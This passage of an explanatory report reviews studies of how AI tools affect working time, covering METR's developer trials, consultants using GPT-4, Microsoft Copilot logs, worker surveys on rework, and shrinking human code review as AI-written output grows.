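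Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by about 19%. Economists and machine-learning experts who forecast the result were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers recorded their hours fairly accurately. For the issues that had recordings, Becker and colleagues estimated a slowdown of 24% from the reported times and 25% from the length of the recordings. But the developers misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI, which nobody could observe.

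They predicted which issues suited AI best more accurately than they predicted its average effect on their time. AI didn't slow them down on the issues where they had forecast the largest savings, at least a third of the time each issue would take.

One possible reason for the gap is that working with AI was less tiring. One developer said it "felt like less effort", and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems, though a third noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. Mozannar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 24 programmers in which Copilot did not significantly reduce the time taken, but the participants clearly preferred to have it.

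Easier work may well be worth having, even if it takes a little longer. But the effect on oversight depends on which effort the AI removed. Developers who no longer type routine code can still examine it closely, but they may miss faults in the AI's solution if they have stopped thinking about the problem. The trial didn't measure attention, so its results can't distinguish between these cases.

### One trial, several averages

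Lijo used METR's published data to show that the size of the slowdown depends on how one averages. Suppose that two issues take 60 minutes each without AI, and that with AI one takes 30 minutes and the other 120. On a logarithmic scale, the halving and the doubling cancel out, so the average change is zero. But the developer's total time rises from 120 minutes to 150, an increase of 25%.

The regression on logarithms gives the first kind of average, which describes a typical issue. A manager who pays by the hour would want the second. Lijo calculated both from METR's 246 issues, correcting for difficulty:

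| Question | Change with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How much longer did a typical issue take? | +19% | −0.2% to +42% |
| How many more hours did all the work take? | +24% | +0.4% to +53% |

The second figure is higher mainly because completion times varied more with AI, and a few very long issues add a lot of hours.

Lijo used a method designed for small numbers of participants, so his interval for the typical issue is wider than METR's and just includes zero. The trial is therefore weaker evidence that AI slowed these developers down than the headline figure suggests. It is much stronger evidence that they were wrong to think AI had saved them 20% of their time, since even Lijo's interval is far from that figure.

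It is hard to tell from the data how often AI helped, because developers did each issue only once, either with AI or without it. Suppose two issues took 50 and 150 minutes with AI, and two similar ones took 60 and 160 without. AI may have saved 10 minutes on each issue. Or it may have cut the first from 160 minutes to 50 and lengthened the second from 60 to 150, in which case it helped on only one. The average saving is 10 minutes in both cases. Lijo applied this reasoning to the whole trial and found that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues.

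A manager therefore can't use the 19% figure to decide which jobs to do without AI. The trial was also too small to reliably detect a small effect. Lijo estimates that it had a good chance of detecting a change of about 25%, but that detecting a 10% change would take about 1,350 issues.

### What happened with later tools

The 19% figure describes the effect of tools from the first half of 2025, not current ones. Even then, Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that an AI agent working alone could often write the core of a solution, though it tended to leave out documentation and tests. They also expected more reliable AI to speed up developers like those in their study.

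METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks, and a random draw again decided whether they could use AI. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the new developers was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out no effect.

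METR warns that these figures probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20 without it. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

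The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In a later version of *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker and colleagues added that developers who rely heavily on AI may have been less likely to join.

Agents also made task times harder to measure. Some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran, and then had trouble reporting how long the first task had taken. If a developer supervises two agents on separate tasks for an hour, adding the full hour to both tasks counts it twice, and dividing it between them takes guesswork. Some developers also said that their code, or the amount of testing and documentation they added, differed depending on whether they had AI, so the times with and without AI may not be for work of equal quality.

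Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the change. That seems fair. The second experiment is a good reason to stop citing the slowdown as current, but it doesn't provide a reliable speed-up figure to replace it. Its estimates also cover total time, so they don't show whether developers checked the agents' work more or less than they had checked Cursor's.

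In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared a coding agent with the older kind of assistant, which suggests code or answers questions. Their participants regularly used the older kind. The agent reduced the effort users needed to finish tasks, and it completed some that they might not have managed alone. Chen and colleagues also found that making sure users adequately understand what an agent does remains a challenge. Users who don't follow what the agent did will find its work hard to check, so some of the effort saved may be effort they should have spent on checking.

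### When AI saves time and adds wrong answers

The developers in METR's study needed a colleague to approve their code, so a poor AI draft slowed them down. When nobody sends bad work back, people can hand over a poor draft quickly, with its errors left in. This may have happened to the management consultants studied by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), whose results Lijo reports. Some consultants had GPT-4, some had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it, and a control group worked without AI.

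On a task that suited GPT-4, AI cut the consultants' time by 25% and raised their quality scores by at least 30%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had also picked a second task in advance that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. On this one, the consultants with AI were faster and more often wrong:

| Group | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% |
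| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 with prompting overview | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% |

To decide whether the saving was worth it, one has to put a price on a wrong answer. Lijo calculates the price at which AI neither gains nor loses time overall:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task / extra wrong answers per task

For the group with the overview, using AI on this task saved time overall only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes (11.5/0.245). For the group with GPT-4 alone, the limit was about 49 minutes (6.8/0.139).

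If undoing a wrong answer takes an hour, the extra errors in the group with the overview add 0.245 × 60, or 14.7 minutes per task. The consultants saved 11.5 minutes per task, so using AI adds about 3 minutes overall. If undoing a wrong answer takes ten hours, using AI adds more than two hours per task. A client who has acted on bad advice can rarely put things right in 48 minutes, and Lijo doubts that many clients would accept the trade-off.

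Consultants who received the prompting overview finished almost five minutes sooner than those with GPT-4 alone and gave about 11 more wrong answers per hundred. The overview may have made them more confident in the AI or helped them produce a convincing answer sooner. It isn't possible to tell from the times and scores, because they don't include how long anyone spent checking.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the task because GPT-4 was bad at it, so their result doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. A newer model may well get this task right, but the break-even calculation will still apply to the tasks it gets wrong, provided that users can't tell in advance which ones those are. AI can also have the opposite effect, as with physicians who took longer with it but reasoned somewhat better.

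### Checking that comes later

Timing stops when the consultants hand in an answer, so it excludes any time a manager or client would later spend on a mistake. To count the errors left in the finished work, Lijo recommends that experimenters have an auditor check both groups' answers without knowing who used AI.

In METR's first trial, developers also recorded the time they spent on fixes after review, but not how long the reviewer took to read the code. METR told them to enter zero minutes if the reviewer approved the pull request without asking for changes or if nobody reviewed it, so a zero doesn't show whether anyone checked the code. Becker and colleagues explain that some contributors to open-source projects review in depth and others merge changes without any review.

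The reviewers may also have had more to read. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more code for each hour they had forecast the issue would take without it. There were so few developers that the difference could be due to chance, and longer code doesn't always take longer to review. If it did here, the 19% figure doesn't include the reviewers' extra time.

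## Activity logs and surveys of the working week

A writer who finishes an announcement 12 minutes early might spend the time starting another, which she will also have to check, or correcting a colleague's AI draft. A study that timed only the first announcement would not record this extra work. To find out where saved time goes, researchers have followed people over weeks and months through software logs, employment records and questionnaires.

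### Microsoft's randomised trial

The study with the strongest design comes from Microsoft, which sells the product it tested. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is separate from GitHub Copilot. It is built into Outlook, Word and Teams, and it summarises email threads, drafts text and takes notes on video meetings. Microsoft asked the firms to keep the random assignment in place for six months, but workers could choose how much to use the assistant.

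The logs gave these results, in hours per week:

| Activity | Average before | Change with a licence | Change with regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Working time in blocks without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Teams meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 (may be chance) | +0.2 (may be chance) |
| Word, among its regular users | 1.6 | +0.1 (may be chance) | +0.2 (may be chance) |

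The third column averages over everyone who received a licence, including the one in ten who never used it. The last column is an estimate for people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks because they had a licence. Dillon and colleagues calculated it this way:

effect of regular use = effect of a licence / extra share of regular users due to licences

For email, dividing 1.29 hours by 3.56 hours gives the share of workers whom licences turned into regular users, about 36%. The 3.56-hour figure rests on the assumption that licences saved no time for anyone else. If occasional users also saved a little time, that figure is too high, so 1.29 hours is safer to use.

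Workers with a licence replied to about as many email threads as before, and no more slowly. It is less clear what they did with the time they saved. The extra hours "without email" are blocks of at least 30 minutes in which Outlook was idle, so they would tend to grow when people used Outlook less, whatever they did instead. Workers did not complete more documents. Regular users finished co-written ones about three days sooner, but this is elapsed time and doesn't show how long anyone worked on them.

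Dillon and colleagues had no access to the content of the emails and documents, so they couldn't observe workers checking Copilot's output. Suppose two workers each receive a summary of a 40-message thread. One acts on it at once, while the other opens the thread to confirm the deadline. The first spends less time on email because she checks less. A worker who types for an hour in Word and one who spends the hour checking a Copilot draft there would have the same total time in Word.

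The trial was also poorly suited to detecting work that AI users pass on to colleagues, because only about 12% of the typical participant's close coworkers had a licence. If a whole department uses Copilot, each person may receive more drafts to correct, and the time saved on email may be smaller.

Microsoft's companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), finds a smaller saving of half an hour a week, but for reading email alone. Meeting time barely changed on average, but significant falls were as common among firms as significant rises. The report suggests that some workers may have responded to better meetings by moving more work into them.

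### Open-source developers with free access

Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, studied 187,489 developers over two years from mid-2022. Two of the five authors work for Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub. GitHub ranked open-source projects by a secret formula and gave free GitHub Copilot to developers who maintained the top ones. The researchers compared developers just above and just below the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity design. These developers should be similar in other ways, so the free access is the likely cause of any sharp difference in their activity.

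Free access raised coding from about 44% of a developer's logged activities to 49%, while project management fell from about 40% to 30%. These are shares of events, not hours, so uploading one line of code counts as much as uploading a thousand, and closing an issue counts as much as a long review.

The logs record reviews of other people's pull requests, which are classed as project management, but not the time a developer spends reading Copilot suggestions in her own editor. Developers with free access to Copilot did less of this reviewing, asked colleagues for fewer reviews, and opened slightly fewer pull requests, while uploading more code directly to projects. On average, they worked in projects with 17 fewer collaborators, compared with a baseline of 22.

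Hoffmann and colleagues interpret this as developers getting from Copilot the help they used to get from people. Some of the lost collaboration was probably a nuisance. But when developers upload code directly, other people may examine a smaller share of the changes.

The quality measures don't suggest harm. Projects eligible for free Copilot had 33.9% fewer critical security vulnerabilities. But the records include only vulnerabilities that people have found, and a project with fewer people reading its code may find fewer.

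The direction of the shift away from project management is more credible than its size, which is hard to reconcile with how few developers used Copilot. Near the cut-off, about 10% of developers without free access used it at some point, compared with 16% of those with free access. Even if all of the 16% had stopped doing project management, its average share would have fallen by only about 6.5 percentage points, not the reported 10, unless they had started with more of it than other developers. Hoffmann and colleagues note that their data exclude Copilot use through company licences, which may explain part of the gap.

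### Where Danish workers put the time they saved

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares what workers in Denmark said about AI with official records of their hours. The survey, carried out in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, law, software development and teaching. The study compares how the hours and earnings of chatbot users and non-users changed after ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

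They found no effect on either and could rule out average effects larger than 2%, or 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. The comparison isn't randomized, so it assumes that the two groups, whose paths had been similar before, would have followed the same path without chatbots.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, put the average time saved by using chatbots at only 3%, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. In the 2024 survey, 85% of chatbot users said they used the saved time for other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. People could give more than one answer, so these shares overlap.

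Some of the time went to work that AI had created. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 17% where employers actively supported their use. Humlum and Vestergaard categorized these tasks from workers' own descriptions and found that 35% were quality review, ethics and compliance, about 42% were generating content, and about 26% were fitting AI into existing work.

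Some people who didn't use AI also had to supervise its use. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it. A study that measured only the time users saved would leave out these teachers.

The survey captures checking only if the worker thinks of it as a new task. A lawyer who used to correct a trainee's contracts and now corrects a chatbot's might not report it. The 35% is also a share of tasks, so it can't be converted into hours. A worker who glances at a chatbot's output once a month and one who reviews it all day could each report one new task.

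### Surveys that ask about rework

Other surveys asked workers directly how much time they spend correcting AI output. Most of these surveys come from companies that sell AI products or advice.

Workday's *Beyond Productivity* reports that rework cancels out about 37% of the time that AI saves. Workday sells software for managing staff and finances, including AI products. Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 people for the report in November 2025, half of them directors or above. All worked full time at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue and used AI or encountered it in their daily work.

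Workday calculated the figure by dividing two estimates:

"AI tax" = hours spent fixing poor AI output from others / hours saved through one's own use of AI

Respondents chose from ranges of hours, and Workday used the midpoint of each range. If someone saves five hours with AI and spends two hours repairing her colleagues' AI-written slides, her AI tax is 40%. The two hours are a real burden, but she spends them on different work from the drafts on which she saved five hours. The numerator excludes the time she spends repairing her own AI drafts. Workday also didn't subtract the time she would have spent fixing her colleagues' slides if they had written them badly by hand.

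The report is also inconsistent about how carefully people check. On one page, 77% of the group with high savings and heavy rework check AI output with more rigour than human work. On another, 77% of the group check it with "the same or more rigor". The second wording includes people who check AI and human drafts equally carefully, so the figure can't be used as evidence of extra checking.

The Work AI Institute, whose contributors include academics from Stanford and Berkeley, surveyed 6,000 people who do most of their work on computers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Its sponsor, Glean, sells AI tools that search a company's documents and data. According to Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), workers reported saving about 11 hours a week and spending 6.4 hours on what the institute calls "botsitting".

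Botsitting covers giving the AI background information, supervising it, debugging, cleaning up its output and switching between tools. Most of this is supervision, but switching between tools is not. The 6.4 hours a week spent botsitting were 37% of people's time with AI, which implies a total of about 17 hours a week. They spent 36% of their time with AI using it to do the work itself.

Among AI users, 69% admitted to passing on work that they had not verified, did not fully understand or could not confidently stand behind, and 41% sometimes delivered work they could not explain if asked. The Los Angeles Times, in *AI is cutting hours of office work*, retells a case from the report in which a junior software engineer pasted in thousands of lines of AI-generated code before going to bed. Part of the code was broken, and a senior engineer who was already behind on a deadline had to untangle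 it while the junior struggled to explain it.

Glean blames much of the extra work on AI tools that lack access to company information, the problem its own products are meant to solve. Workers whose AI lacked such information were more likely to clean up its output at least weekly (35% compared with 24%). The explanation is plausible, but those workers may also have had harder jobs or less training.

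Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on adopting AI, surveyed 11,749 employees and found that 52% spend more time reviewing and correcting. This figure doesn't measure how much more time they spend, since it would include both someone who spends an extra five minutes a week and someone who spends an extra five hours.

The research organisation Epoch AI instead asked 1,106 employed American adults about ten specific, common work tasks in July 2026 (*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI*, 2026). The polling firm Ipsos drew the respondents from a panel that it recruits by sampling addresses, so they should represent American workers better than a sample of volunteers would.

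Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, including 6% without any changes. They reported revising another 27% more extensively and heavily reworking or mostly redoing 5%. These figures suggest less repair than the vendors' surveys do, but they don't measure checking. If neither makes any edits, an accountant who spends an hour confirming every figure in a table is counted the same as one who never opens the source documents.

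Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and whether they saved time. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Epoch AI points out that workers may choose to do more of a task or do it better, so the extra time doesn't always mean that AI hindered them.

### Why the surveys can't be averaged

It would be tempting to combine these surveys into one estimate of how much saved time returns as supervision, especially as the same number keeps appearing. But it means something different each time:

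| Survey | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Workday | 37% | Time spent fixing others' poor AI output, relative to time saved through one's own use of AI |
| Glean | 37% | Share of time with AI that goes to botsitting |
| Epoch AI | 37% | Share of tasks on which workers save time when AI does part of the work |
| BCG | 52% | Share of employees who spend more time reviewing and correcting |

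Workday's kind of ratio, calculated from Glean's figures, is 6.4/11, or 58%. The hours differ even more. Workday reports that "highly engaged" employees lose 1.5 weeks per year to fixing AI output, or a little over an hour a week. Glean's figure for botsitting is more than five times as high, partly because it also includes supplying information and supervising.

It is also unclear whether people report savings before or after subtracting supervision. Suppose a report used to take an analyst five hours. With AI, she spends two hours prompting and editing and one hour checking, so she saves two hours overall. If she reports saving two hours, subtracting the hour of checking counts it twice. The subtraction is correct if she reports three because she thought only of the drafting. In Glean's survey, the true saving could therefore be the reported 11 hours, or 4.6 hours after subtracting botsitting.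 Respondents probably differ in which figure they report.

The surveys also lack a common baseline. If an analyst spends an hour checking an AI draft but used to spend half an hour rereading her own, AI has added half an hour of checking. Only a question about the change in checking time would measure this, and BCG's 52% figure doesn't give the change in hours.

Surveys also rely on recall. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect even on tasks they had just finished, and a typical week is harder to remember. Someone may remember one disastrous AI slide deck and forget a dozen quick checks, or the reverse.

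The surveys also covered different people. Workday excluded anyone with no exposure to AI at work, while Humlum and Vestergaard included non-users. Their Danish survey took place a year before Workday's and Glean's, when AI was weaker. Some of the difference between an average saving of about one hour in Denmark and 11 hours in Glean's survey may be real, but there is no way to work out how much.

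### Confidence and critical thinking

The hours people spend checking AI output don't measure how hard they think about it. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used AI at work. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. Workers also said their effort had shifted from finding information to verifying it and fitting the AI's answer to the task.

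This could be a sign of overreliance, or people may sensibly put less effort into checking AI's work on tasks it does well. Lee and colleagues couldn't distinguish between the two because they had only the workers' own accounts, which don't show whether the AI's answers were right. The survey also can't establish whether confidence reduced critical thinking or whether thinking less about an answer made people more confident in it.

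### More work and more fatigue

For *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Ranganathan and Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 employees. The company offered AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and often worked into breaks and evenings.

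Product managers and designers began to write code, and engineers then spent more time reviewing and correcting their colleagues' AI-assisted work. Some of these requests were informal, such as a quick question or a favour. This informal supervision does not appear in review logs or in product managers' estimates of time saved. Employees also kept several AI tasks running at once and often stopped what they were doing to check on them.

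A study of one company without a comparison group can't show how common this is, and a growing technology company might have worked its staff harder anyway. The study is more useful for explaining how time savings disappear. The employees used the saved time to start more work, some of which someone else had to check. The Danish finding that most users move saved time to other tasks fits this account, but it would also fit workers using the time to answer customers' calls.

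Another BCG study, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States about mental fatigue. Of those who used AI, 14% reported mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond what they could cope with. Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported about 12% more mental fatigue than those whose use required little. But workers who used AI to take over routine tasks reported less burnout.

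The two findings are compatible, because AI can remove dull work and still leave a person with a day full of judging whether its output is right. If so, an hour of supervision may be more tiring than the hour of drafting it replaced. A tired reviewer may also miss more errors, but the survey doesn't test that. It is also possible that people with demanding jobs oversee more AI and would be tired without it.

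### Do heavy users check more because they gain more?

Workday presents the keenest AI users as the most burdened because they spend the most time verifying and correcting output. They may check more because AI is worth using on more of their work, in which case they could still save the most time overall. For example, an employee who uses AI for one memo a week might save an hour of drafting and spend 15 minutes checking, a net gain of 45 minutes. Another who uses it for eight such memos would save eight hours and spend two hours checking, a net gain of six hours.

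Epoch AI's results give this reading some support. Workers saved time on 37% of tasks when AI did part of the task, and on 53% when it did most or all of it. In each case, about one in six tasks took longer. But Epoch AI acknowledges that people may hand over most of a task only when they already know that AI does it well.

Glean reports the opposite, that people who spend a greater share of their time in AI tools have worse outcomes. This could mean that heavy use is wasteful, or that people whose AI works badly need more time to get useful results.

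The favourable reading also doesn't fully explain Workday's figures, because the hours of fixing they include are spent on other people's output. A heavy user's own time savings don't explain why she would receive worse slides from her colleagues. She may work in a team where everyone uses AI heavily, and that team could still save more time than it loses, but the employees who save the most time need not be the ones who do the most fixing.

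## Code review when output grows faster than reviewers

Code review is the best-recorded kind of supervision. When a manager forwards a colleague's AI-written memo, by comparison, nothing records whether she read it carefully or at all. GitHub and similar sites, where programmers store code and discuss changes to it, attach an account name and a time stamp to every pull request, comment and approval. Researchers can therefore count how many changes a company produced over several years, how many a second person reviewed and how many drew a written comment, without relying on anyone's memory. The record doesn't show how long a reviewer spent reading.

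### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. It paid for Cursor and later Claude Code, without limiting their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

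The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were active. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to cover. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%.

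### Where the extra load went

"Twice the load" could mean twice as many reviews, reviews that take twice as long, or a pile of changes that nobody reads. The identity for checking time (outputs × coverage × minutes per examined output) helps to separate these. Starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company's growth and its review shares give roughly these numbers:

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
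|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person, with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by a person, silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The doubled load per reviewer overstates the increase in what each person reviewed, because it includes pull requests that no human reviewed. The table shows that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, or about 1.6 times as many per reviewer. These figures are approximate, since the table applies rounded shares to the growth in volume and assumes that the shares and the growth start from the same months.

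Nearly all of that increase was in silent approvals. The number of pull requests with a written comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. Individual reviewers showed the same pattern. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

The growth in silent approvals doesn't prove that reviewers became careless, but it is hard to see where they would have found time to read carefully. Suppose a reviewer used to spend five hours a week on ten pull requests, or 30 minutes each. If she now has 16 to review in the same five hours, she has about 19 minutes for each, and the typical one is 1.7 times as long. Reading them all at her old pace per line would take almost 14 hours. The company's records don't show whether reviewers found those hours, learned to read faster or read less.

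### Longer waits for AI-written changes

He and colleagues also compared AI-labelled pull requests with others that the same author opened in the same month. Their regression has this form:

log(review time) = author effect + month effect + β × AI + size controls + error

AI is 1 for labelled pull requests and 0 for others, and the size controls are the numbers of lines and files changed. For the months after the goal was announced, β is 0.181, so labelled pull requests took about 20% longer (e^0.181 ≈ 1.20) from the first human review until someone merged or closed them. They also waited about 15% longer for that first review and received about 9% more human comments, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision.

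He and colleagues take the extra comments as a sign that reviewers engaged more with these changes. That is plausible, but the 20% is calendar time, which would also increase if reviewers had full queues and took longer to return to changes they had already commented on. Changes with the AI label may also involve harder work in ways that the number of lines doesn't capture.

The time within which 90% of the company's merged pull requests went from first commit to merge rose to about 66 hours during 2025, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a written human comment, it rose from 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because fewer pull requests were in this slower group. Late in the period, the company had begun sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

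### Reverts and follow-up fixes

If hurried reviewers let more faulty code through, developers should later have to undo or repair more of it. He and colleagues measured both. The share of pull requests that revert (undo) an earlier change fell slightly across the company. The researchers also checked whether developers opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of having a pull request merged. Developers did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled pull requests, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than with fixes in particular.

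These results count against a sudden collapse in quality. They are much weaker evidence that review still catches what it used to, because a fault shows up in them only under narrow conditions:

- Someone has to notice the fault. A security hole that nobody has exploited yet leads to no revert and no fix.
- For the follow-up measure, the same author has to fix it, in the same repository, within 7 or 14 days. A colleague's repair three weeks later doesn't count.
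- The fix has to stand out from ordinary work. Authors opened a bug fix within a week of 45.5% of pull requests anyway, and He and colleagues couldn't check whether the fix touched the same files.

Both measures would also miss code that works but is hard to maintain. If volume triples while the share of faulty changes that get through stays the same, three times as many faulty changes end up in the product.

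At April 2026 levels of AI use, the company's developers were opening 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, but only 2.1 times as many new features. The extra fixes might be for old bugs that developers finally had time for, or for new ones that AI introduced. He and colleagues couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

### Why the company's figures are not a trial

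Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and those who started early had already been far more productive than their colleagues. He et al. therefore measured how each developer's output changed after adopting AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, assumes that output in both groups would have changed in the same way if the adopters had not started using AI. Pull requests rose by an average of 14% to 42% when a developer adopted AI, depending on the version of the method, and the lowest estimates could be due to chance.

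The review figures are even weaker evidence. Volume, coverage and silent approvals were each tracked over time at one company, with no comparison group, and He and colleagues report them as descriptive. AI was surely one reason coverage fell, since it produced most of the extra volume, but managers also decided to let automation approve some changes. Another company with the same increase in code could have kept human coverage at 89% by accepting a longer queue or hiring more reviewers.

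This company was also unusually keen on AI and had set a public target that counted merged pull requests. Carefully reviewing a colleague's code did not raise an engineer's own count. A firm that also counted reviews might see a smaller shift towards silent approval.

### Review coverage in open-source AI projects

The company's experience matters more because other projects also fell behind on reviewing. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they could detect no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Between those periods, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%.

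Human review held up better in Bodkin and colleagues' data than at He and colleagues' company. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, much as in 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the figures by contributor.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Nine contributors each submit 10 AI-assisted pull requests, and colleagues review 80% of them, the usual rate for other work. A tenth contributor submits 90, and colleagues review 64%. The review rate across all these pull requests is 72%, which is 8 points below the usual rate. The average of the ten contributors' rates is 78.4%, only 1.6 points below. The tenth contributor accounts for the whole gap in both figures, but has more effect on the first because it counts every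 pull request equally.

The weighted figure is the better guide to whether reviewers neglect code because AI wrote it, and it suggests that they don't. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and also found that the AI label made no difference to the chance of a human review. The unweighted figure is the right one for judging how much unreviewed code is in the product, because it counts every one of the prolific contributor's 32 unreviewed changes.

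Written comments declined much more than coverage did. By June 2026, reviewers left 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on pull requests with no detected AI use. AI may also explain part of the decline in the second group, because Bodkin and colleagues could detect only AI use that left a trace, which they found in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period.

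If contributors submit 2.8 times as much code and reviewers write as many comments as before, the number of comments per line falls to about 35% of what it was. This is close to the decline Bodkin and colleagues observed. The median reviewer at the company similarly kept commenting on three pull requests a month, regardless of volume. The growth in code could therefore explain most of the decline, even if no reviewer put in less effort. But each line would still get about a third as much scrutiny as before, unless the added lines are repetitive code that needs little comment or AI has already fixed the small faults that reviewers used to point out.

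Bodkin and colleagues separately grouped 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter, a volume that suggests automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but fewer than 30% at the lowest point. Among repositories that were active throughout, the rate fell only to about 40%, so some of the drop comes from a change in which projects the data cover.

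### A much larger gap, and how to read it

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, compared pull requests in the same popular open-source repositories over the same period. Among merged pull requests that a person had written with an AI agent, 79.0% received no review or comment from any other person, compared with 19.8% of those written by people alone.

The comparison doesn't account for the purpose of the changes. Gao and colleagues suspect that people gave AI the easy jobs, and a one-line correction to a manual needs less review than a new login system. The AI-assisted pull requests came from only 1,797 people, while the others came from 24,000, so a few prolific people may have shaped the result, as in Bodkin and colleagues' data.

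The way Gao and colleagues counted reviewers matters too. Only 1.3% of pull requests that agents opened from their own accounts closed without any human review or comment. The person who gave the agent its task probably counts as an outside reviewer when the agent's account opens the pull request, but as the author when she opens it herself. She may read the code just as carefully in both cases. This explanation is likelier than maintainers watching agents closely and ignoring people who use them.

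Even so, a second person looked at few of these changes. An author who misunderstood a requirement when writing the prompt is poorly placed to notice the mistake. The largest group of AI-assisted pull requests came from people who had not contributed code to the project before, and these took about four hours to merge on average. Newcomers working without AI waited 3.7 days and received more reviews than established contributors did.

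### Who does the extra reviewing

The average load per reviewer is a poor guide to the load on the busiest reviewers. At He and colleagues' company, a few very busy reviewers raised the average number of reviews well above the median.

In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied core open-source developers, the people who keep a project running. They attribute these developers' lost productivity to extra maintenance work and to technical debt, meaning shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. According to He and colleagues' summary of the study, the extra output leaves maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

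Hoffmann and colleagues found that maintainers with free Copilot spent less of their activity on project management, including reviews. This is compatible with a heavier review load, since a maintainer's own assistant can lighten her work while other people use theirs to submit more for her to review. An hour a maintainer loses to this extra review may also hurt the project more than an hour saved by a contributor helps it, because core developers are best able to write the difficult parts themselves.

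### What reviewers say they do differently

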